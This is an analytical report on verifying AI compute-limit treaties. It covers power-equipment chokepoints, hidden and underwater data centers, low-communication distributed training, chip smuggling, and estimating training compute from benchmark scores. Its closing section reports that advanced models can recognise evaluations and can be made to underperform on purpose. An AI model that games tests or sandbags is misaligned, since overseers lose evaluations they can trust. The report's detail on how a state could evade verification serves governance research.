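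The site's transformers are too small a share of world supply to be noticeable in any total. Even if factories produced only a quarter of the 4,700 GVA, the share would be about 0.015 percent. A verifier could find the order only by examining a great many individual sales. International trade in power transformers was worth $13.5 billion in 2023. Recent European contracts for mid-sized units cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest. At those prices, $13.5 billion would buy the transformers for more than 2,000 sites like this one.

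The share of turbines is close to the share of chips, but a verifier would learn much less from the turbines. Seventy thousand missing AI chips are probably being used for AI work somewhere, whereas four missing turbines could be in any power plant.

A violator could also afford to keep spare transformers. At the European prices, the three main transformers would cost between $5 million and $6.5 million. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips, or $4 billion to $5 billion for 100 MW. Buying a second set of transformers years in advance would therefore add less than 0.2 percent to the cost. A second set of chips would cost billions and lose value in storage.

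### A shortage is not a chokepoint

In a shortage, buyers want more than factories can make, so they wait longer and pay more. A chokepoint lets someone see who is buying and refuse to sell. The two can occur together, but a chokepoint remains after the shortage ends. Export controls could still keep ASML's lithography machines out of China if the company had machines to spare, whereas a buyer refused by one transformer maker could go to another that had spare units.

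| | Few producers | Little use outside AI | Easy to count and identify | Short life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, with good sales records | Yes |
| Large transformers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gas turbines | Mostly | No | Yes, if large | No |
| Cooling equipment | No | No | Poorly | No |
| Grid connections | Yes, but the government being checked may control them | Partly, since data centers dominate some queues | Yes | No |

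The transformer shortage doesn't slow everyone equally. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered medium-sized units to the United States in six months and very large ones in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* reports that a Hitachi Energy executive expected this kind of equipment to remain in short supply but Chinese suppliers to keep delivering well. China may therefore have the shortest waits, and it may also be the state that an agreement most needs to check.

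The shortage may also be starting to pass. In its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 GVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, about 4 percent of the current total. Rystad also says the longest waits could ease within a year. S&P Global says turbine manufacturers' plans could raise annual production capacity by about 30 percent by 2030.

Others expect the waits to last. Hitachi Energy's chief executive said in January that demand had not yet peaked. Another Hitachi Energy executive explained in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that new factories are slow to build, partly because their own equipment can take two to four years to arrive. According to S&P Global, Siemens Energy raised its forecast for the world's annual turbine additions in June 2026 to between 110 and 120 GW. That is around twice the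 capacity the IEA gives for the leading makers. The shortage could well continue into the 2030s, but an AI agreement may have to last longer.

Better chokepoints may exist further up the supply chain. A trade article, *Gas-Fired Power Plants*, attributes the turbine shortage mainly to highly specialized upstream suppliers. If only a few companies make a critical part, counting those parts could give a reliable count of turbines, but it would not show which turbines power AI.

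Gallium, a metal used in advanced power electronics, is one of the clearest chokepoints. China refines 95 percent of the world's gallium, and the IEA projects that data centers could need up to a tenth of today's supply in 2030. China could restrict other countries' data centers by withholding gallium, but other countries can't use this chokepoint to check China's data centers.

### Who would see the order

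This evidence is most useful as an early warning. A satellite might give four to eight months' notice of a site that the verifier did not already suspect. A large transformer order can come one to three years before delivery, and a turbine order up to five. The IEA finds that buyers in Europe and the United States now reserve factory slots and often have to negotiate years in advance. By early 2025, for example, the American company Virginia Transformer had contracts to supply data centers in 2026 and 2027.

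The grid operator would often be the first outsider to learn of a site, from its request for a grid connection. Equipment makers would learn of it when the developer asked for a quotation or reserved a production slot. Customs officials would see an imported transformer only when it arrived, perhaps a few months before the site opened. The verifier could use any of these records to decide where to point a satellite.

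A foreign verifier would see many more purchases of power equipment in the United States than in China. Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that imports would meet about 80 percent of American demand for power transformers in 2025. Power Peak Digest reports that Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe supplied 70 percent of American imports of the largest units that year. China could therefore learn about some American projects from its own manufacturers, but the United States could not learn in this way about a Chinese project that bought Chinese transformers and connected to a state-owned grid.

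An agreement could try to correct this by requiring every maker to report large orders. Inspectors would need access to factory records to check the reports. With some 400 transformer plants worldwide, this would be a much bigger task than monitoring the few factories that make AI chips. China, which has the largest share of the industry, would also have to open its plants to inspection. In return, the United States would get a list of customers, mostly utilities and factories.

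The warning would be shortest for small sites, which are already the hardest to find. A 14 MW site, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, could use transformers of less than 20 MVA, while the waits of more than a year that Rystad reports are for larger units. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that American buyers waited an average of 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025 for the small distribution transformers that any factory or office complex might order.

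## Facilities that are hidden or divided among many sites

Small sites are hard to find even when nobody is hiding them, and a state that broke an agreement would probably try to hide its facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a verifier to find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them. But they conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

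A state could exceed most of the proposed limits with sites in this range. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in under ten months.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. They count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which public research has traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This ceiling depends on production and ownership records, so a verifier who lost track of chip production could no longer estimate it. They also warn that researchers have done little work on active concealment and that its effects are very uncertain.

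### On land, underground and under water

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied underwater sites in detail and briefly compared them with alternatives on land. They consider an ordinary-looking industrial building the easiest option for a violator and an underwater site the hardest.

| | Visibility during construction | Visibility in operation | Cost to the violator |
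|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking industrial building | Lowest, because deliveries and workers look like those of any factory | Heat and electricity use remain | Lowest |
| Underground site | Excavation is visible, but its purpose may not be | Heat and electricity use remain, but the building is out of sight | Higher because of the excavation, though repairs are still fairly easy |
| Underwater site | Highest, because the work needs specialized shipyards and ships | Lowest, apart from maintenance visits | Highest, in both money and delay |

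The evidence for the two land options is thin, because Teague and colleagues give no measurements or costs for them. The entries on heat follow from the fact that nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Putting 100,000 H100s underground would hide the building, but the site would still have to release about 140 MW of heat. A thermal satellite might detect it, but many factories also give off heat, so a verifier would need a reason to suspect that site.

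Underwater data centers exist only on a small scale. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The capsule drew 240 kW, and fewer than 1 percent of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now runs the only commercial underwater sites.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that the site would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing about eight times as much power as Microsoft's. Existing cables could supply the power, and seawater would make cooling easier than on land.

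Repairs would be much harder. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but common faults require someone to reseat a network part or clean an optical fiber by hand. Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even if a state installed a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs. They conclude that such a site would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

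### Detecting an underwater site

Heat is unlikely to reveal a working underwater site outside shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues estimate that a large site in calm, enclosed water could warm the surface by about 0.7 to 2.4 °C, compared with natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In most open coastal water, the warming would be smaller than the natural variation. SatVu's new thermal satellite takes sharp images but doesn't record the wavelengths needed to measure sea temperature accurately. The satellites that do record them have much lower resolution.

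Sound is slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum at a steady, predictable frequency, but a sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect it, which is inside the 22 km of sea that a coastal state controls. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone, so a verifier would have to confirm the source, probably with sonar. An agreement could permit seabed microphones and surveys by underwater vehicles, and a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

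Building an undersea facility would be much more visible. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a large site needs. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify any that stop broadcasting. Satellites can also monitor the shipyards.

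This advantage is limited because ship tracking would miss a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, and mass production of capsules could spread the work among more factories. However, a site used for large-scale training would need regular maintenance, so ships would have to keep returning to it.

An underwater site is easiest to detect while it is being built, whereas a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running. Teague and colleagues think buildings on land are the likelier choice, because the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs the advantage of being hard to detect later. Researchers have studied concealed sites of this kind the least.

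### Training with little communication between sites

A violator could also divide the computing among several smaller sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections, because the chips exchange results after every step. In low-communication training, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps. The sites then combine their changes:

average change = sum of (each site's copy − last shared model) ÷ number of sites

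new shared model = last shared model + step size × average change

Every site continues training from the new shared model, and the cycle repeats. The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. It also carries some of the direction of earlier updates into the next one, which produces a better model than simple averaging.

The largest run of this kind with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 training steps. Each update contained only the largest changes, in compressed form, and the rest were saved for later rounds. This reduced the size of an update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. In total, the participants sent over 4,000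 times less data than if they had sent every change in full after every step.

The table compares Covenant-72B with other recent runs. Its compute estimates use a common approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data).

| Run | Parameters | Training data | Separate groups of chips | Approximate compute | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
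| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 82% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | No figure | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | No figure |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 94.5% |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 8 | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 88–100%, depending on simulated failures |

Covenant-72B's participants spent 20 minutes of each round training and about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which gives the 94.5 percent figure. That figure accounts only for time lost to communication. Training could also need more computing to reach the same quality because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

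The results for Covenant-72B don't show how large that second loss is. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent and LLaMA-2 scored 84.3. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models used different data and training methods. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

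Google's experiments offer a better comparison. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained the same 5-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and with eight groups of chips that did not wait for one another. The ordinary version averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the other averaged 69.8 and 58.8. The method also matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters, while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. For the paper's results on more than a million chips, the researchers used only around a thousand real chips and simulated the failures that the larger number would have.

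The paper does not show that the eight groups were far apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained with the same method across four regions of the United States matched the quality of one trained in a single data center.

All of these runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralized run reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on personal devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and argues that not even the Chinese government could secretly recruit that many.

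Training divided among many sites could more easily break an agreement with a low compute threshold. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft superintelligence treaty would allow, so a run slightly more than twice as large would break the limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. How much efficiency a run would lose at that scale is unknown, although Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

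### Why division weakens two kinds of evidence together

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one month takes about 100,000 H100s and 140 MW. If a violator divided it equally, satellite images and electricity records would both become less useful:

| Number of sites | H100s per site | Load per site | What satellite images show | Who else has a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 MW | A large data center | A few hundred data centers, aluminum smelters and the largest cryptocurrency mines |
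| 10 | 10,000 | 14 MW | A site near the limit of reliable detection | Chip factories, paper mills and most cryptocurrency mines |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Cooling equipment like a supermarket's | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |

Satellite images and electricity records both depend on the size of each site as evidence, so dividing the run among many sites weakens both at once. A verifier who searches the images first and then checks the records therefore gets less protection than if the two methods failed for unrelated reasons.

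Dividing a facility among many sites doesn't affect a chip count, because the violator still needs 100,000 chips, or slightly more if the division makes training less efficient. Total electricity use doesn't fall either, but an extra 140 MW is too small to stand out in a large country's consumption.

Dividing training among many sites also weakens one chip-based check, Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. A training method that needs 100 times less bandwidth could work over a connection too slow for ordinary training, so the limit would have to be much tighter.

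On the other hand, every additional site gives the verifier another chance to discover the project. If each discovery is independent:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − chance of finding each site)^number of sites

Suppose a verifier has a 90 percent chance of finding one large site. If the violator used ten smaller sites instead, a 21 percent chance of finding each would give the verifier the same 90 percent chance of finding at least one. With 100 sites, a 2.3 percent chance of finding each would be enough. Dividing a facility therefore helps a violator avoid discovery only if the sites become harder to find faster than their number grows.

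Satellite images may well miss small sites, since detection seems to fail below about 10 MW. Human sources seem less likely to miss them, because each site needs staff who might talk. Finding one site might also lead the verifier to the others through shared suppliers or employees. But finding a single 1.4 MW site would not prove that the violator had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier would still have to show that the sites were working together.

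### How large a covert project might be

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent. About half of the 200 million are used for AI research and development, so the open projects have roughly 200 times as much computing for research as the covert one.

This is in the lower part of the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. That range, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, doesn't account for later detection. A member of the project's team thinks a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found, but is less sure of this than of the situation in 2040. The scenario assumes that by then, lie detectors and better methods of verifying AI work would make it possible to rule out a covert project with high confidence.

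Images and electricity records alone would not justify that expectation. The project would draw about 700 MW with H100s, though newer chips might halve that. A single site of that size would be among the world's largest data centers. Dividing the project equally among 50 sites would put 10,000 H100-equivalents at each, which is at the bottom of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say could stay hidden. Finding the project would then depend much more on informants, intelligence services and chip records.

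Chip smuggling suggests that quantities on this scale can escape existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing. Evidence from indictments and investigative reporting accounts for nearly 300,000.

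The median is about 4 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by November 2025, well above the AI Futures Project's range. Once the world had 200 million, the same chips would be only 0.3 percent of the total, within the range. The project's estimate could therefore be reasonable for the scenario but too optimistic for an agreement that began today.

Smuggled chips may be in data centers that nobody has hidden, because getting around American export controls doesn't require hiding a building from satellites. Smuggling does make it harder to carry out Plan A's proposal to trace existing chips through customer records, because the records for a smuggled chip may lead only to its first buyer.

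Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement controls all new chips, the verifier has to search for hidden computing capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips it missed would gradually fail or fall behind newer ones, although they could still be used to exceed a fixed compute limit. One search would not be enough if a chip factory operated outside the agreement, because the factory could keep supplying new chips to sites the verifier had never found.

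## Estimating training compute from a finished model

A training run at a site that the verifier never finds still produces a model, and the state that trained it will probably want to use it. If outsiders can test the model, a verifier could try to estimate the training compute from its scores, because models trained with more compute usually do better. The verifier could then use that estimate to judge whether the run broke a limit.

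Epoch AI already estimates training compute for commercial models whose developers disclose very little. Its results show roughly how much a verifier could learn from a developer that isn't trying to mislead anyone.

### Estimates that start from records

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, describes two preferred methods, both of which use facts about the training run. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, as a verifier with chip records would. The other counts operations, at about six per parameter for each training token, of which two are for running the model and four are for working out how the parameters should change.

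Even a developer with complete records has to make assumptions. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) estimates the compute of two new models to show that they are below the European threshold. It puts the larger one at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, using chip utilization rates that the developer measured while training the smaller model. Assuming 30 percent of peak speed throughout would have given less than half that figure. The difference doesn't matter here, because both figures are under a twentieth of the threshold.

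Outsiders have less information to work with. Epoch's 90 percent ranges extend a factor of 3 in either direction if the developer reports the details, 10 if Epoch has to fill some gaps, and 31 if it has to guess most of the details. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and relies on secondhand reports. A factor of 31 either way would give a 90 percent range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

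### From a test score back to compute

When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the model's size, only the model's performance is left. The link between performance and compute comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A well-known one, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point, predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

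loss = E + A ÷ (parameters)^α + B ÷ (tokens)^β

E is the error that would remain even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and increasing either takes more compute. The constants apply only to one way of building and training a model, so a verifier who doesn't know the method can't look them up.

A verifier would also usually have test scores instead of the loss, and the relationship between the two is noisy. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong option as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that this dependence on the wrong options strongly affects how well compute predicts the score. Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows.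 A tenfold increase in compute can change the score a lot in the middle of the curve but barely changes it near the top, so a test that every good model passes is of little use for distinguishing between them.

Epoch AI deals with these problems by using many tests at once:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. Epoch used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older methods need more compute for the same score.
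3. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating that compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
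|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

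The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information from the developer, but not good enough to enforce a limit. The estimates for the two models closest below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP were both above it, so a verifier using this method would have wrongly accused two developers. The sample is tiny, and the developers had no reason to distort the results.

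By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had crossed the threshold and another 22 that it could neither include nor rule out. It estimated the compute for several of the 33, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from test scores, and it calls such estimates more speculative than most of its others.

The method also needs new reference models regularly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) could relate scores to compute for 77 models because public sources gave the size of each model and of its training data. If developers stopped publishing those details, the fitted relationship would soon be out of date.

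Epoch doesn't trust the method for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, and gives no figure for them. It classes both as probably over the threshold, based partly on the model OpenAI likely built them on and partly on how much computing hardware OpenAI had. So when the finished model doesn't provide enough information, Epoch relies partly on evidence about chips.

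### How fast the compute requirement falls

The curves go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate the two effects. They combined the results of 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

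where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of a model's training methods and data. As methods improve, *b* rises, and a model needs less compute to reach the same capability. The yearly reduction is e raised to the power of (yearly rise in *b* ÷ *k*). With their central values of 0.297 and 0.168, this is a factor of about 6.

The weak point is the value of *k*, which Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate for only three families of models, all from Meta, with four models in each. The central estimates of the yearly reduction for the three families are factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

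Even without any progress in methods, two models that most users would consider equally good might have been trained with quite different amounts of compute. The ten best models on the scale are within about 0.2 units of each other, which under the formula corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute at the central value of *k*.

Other estimates of progress differ because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 2012 to 2023 and considers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It finds a reduction of about 3 times a year, the same rate that Scher and Thiergart cite. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects several similar figures, including a guess of about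 4 by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets much higher numbers. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper takes a series of levels on a published index of model performance and measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

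The yearly fall in compute ranges from a factor of 2 at one level to a factor of 30,000 at another. A commenter on MIRI's full analysis took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter added that newer models may score well because their developers trained them with these tests in mind, or because the test questions had leaked into the training data. Both would make progress look faster than it was. But the commenter agreed that 3 is too low for the speed at which later models catch up with earlier ones. MIRI's own best guess, after considering other studies, is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

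The most recent overview, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates about 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that these numbers might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64, in Epoch's later update | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
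| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | The most capable models, leaving out those trained on another model's outputs |
| Epoch AI's overview | 10 | 2 to 50 | All stages of training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 (best guess 20) | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

A verifier should probably care most about the speed of catching up, even though the evidence for it is the noisiest. The verifier needs to know whether a state could have matched a known model with less compute than the original took, using everything that has become available since, including the outputs of other models. Studies that leave out such shortcuts are less relevant to verification, because a violator would have no reason to avoid the shortcuts.

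Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern design with an older one and finds that the modern design's efficiency advantage grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch's summary, the modern design was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is uncertain because it extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If efficiency does depend on scale, a rate measured on small models could be badly wrong for the runs that an agreement would limit.

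### Judging a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a verifier finds that a new model performs as well as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train two years earlier. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a constant factor each year, the new model needed 10²⁶ FLOP divided by the square of that factor. The last column shows how many H100s could do the run in a month at 40 percent of peak speed.

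| Yearly reduction | Compute needed (FLOP) | Over the limit? | H100s for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Yes | 96,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely | 10,700 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 2,700 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No | 960 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | No | 380 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | No | 27 |

The verifier can't tell whether the developer broke the agreement. At a rate of 3× a year, the estimate exceeds the limit by much less than the average error of Epoch's method, and at every higher rate the developer could have complied. The draft superintelligence treaty's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't solve the problem, because the central estimates fall on both sides of that limit too.

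The result is also too uncertain to direct a search, because 27 H100s would fit in an office, while a run on 10,700 needs a site that satellites may well detect.

A high score is better evidence of a very large training run when no earlier model has reached it, because the developer had no earlier model to catch up with. A major advance in methods could also explain it. A low score doesn't show that a developer kept to a compute limit, because the developer may have used a lot of compute and trained the model badly. According to Epoch, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

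### GPT-5 and training after pretraining

Even for the newest models, higher capability doesn't reliably mean more training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5.

After pretraining a model, developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything afterward. Around September 2024, they found ways to make much better use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of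 ten. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine could now cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine.

An outsider who extrapolated from earlier GPT models would have badly misjudged GPT-5's compute. Each previous generation had used around a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend.

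Estimating compute from capability isn't much better. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods would take about 520 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year over the 2.4 years between the models, the estimate falls to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A factor of 6 gives 1.5 × 10²⁶, and a factor of 16 gives 1.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that estimate is also imprecise. If it is right and GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the estimates based on factors of 3 and 6 are too high.

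Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, because OpenAI had been short of time and of compute for experiments, and its next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. A return to larger runs would restore the usual pattern for a while, but a verifier couldn't know when a new technique would break it again.

Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what an estimate should include. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) compares the training compute of its own small model with that of several others. It leaves reinforcement learning out of its own model's figure and counts different stages of training for each of the others. MIRI's data mostly covers pretraining alone. MIRI considers this acceptable because later training usually adds less than a tenth, but Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase this later part tenfold every four months, so it could soon rival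 pretraining. An agreement would have to define which stages count, and a test score couldn't separate their compute.

It is even harder to tell from a finished model how much compute went into the experiments done to develop it. Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

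### Learning from another model

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, makes performance an even less reliable guide to training compute. The student can imitate the teacher with much less compute than the teacher's own training required. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch reports that it kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

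How much compute a distilled model used depends on what one counts. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) adds the work of running the teacher to the cost of training the student:

distillation compute = 6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical student model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. If its teacher is the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, running the teacher over the same text takes another 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twenty times as much. Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's training compute could therefore be counted as 4 × 10²², 9 × 10²³ or nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is included, and only the last figure is over the European threshold.

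A state that is behind can use distillation to catch up, but not easily to get ahead. Epoch points out that the method reduces the resources needed to reach abilities an existing model already has, without opening up higher ones. Distillation therefore most undermines limits meant to keep existing abilities from spreading.

Starting from someone else's published model has a similar effect. Anyone can download an open model and continue training it, and by May 2026 the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's database counts the original model's compute for models built this way, but a verifier could do the same only if it knew which model the developer had started from. The finished model may show signs of its origin, but a verifier can't tell from its scores alone whether it was trained from scratch.

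### Extra computing at the time of use

A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which can improve the result without any change to the model. On the index that MIRI used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with reasoning and 41 without it, as a commenter under the analysis noted. The gap is nearly two of the steps that MIRI uses to separate capability levels. A verifier who ignored this difference would produce two different estimates of the same model's training compute.

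Comparisons between two models have the same problem. MIRI checked its results by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40 times a year. But it reasoned before answering and used many more tokens. This made it more expensive to run, so some of the apparent saving in training was offset by greater compute use when running the model.

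A verifier could fix the amount of computing allowed in the test. This is the best setting for estimating past training because it would make models easier to compare. But it is a poor setting for judging danger because it would understate what a state with many chips could get from the model.

### Scores that can't be trusted

The discussion so far has assumed that a model's test scores reflect its real ability. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent testers reported that advanced models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and their behavior can change when they do. In experiments, researchers have also used instructions or special training to make models score below their real ability on chosen subjects. These experiments show that models can underperform, but it is much less clear how often they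 do so when nobody has set them up to.

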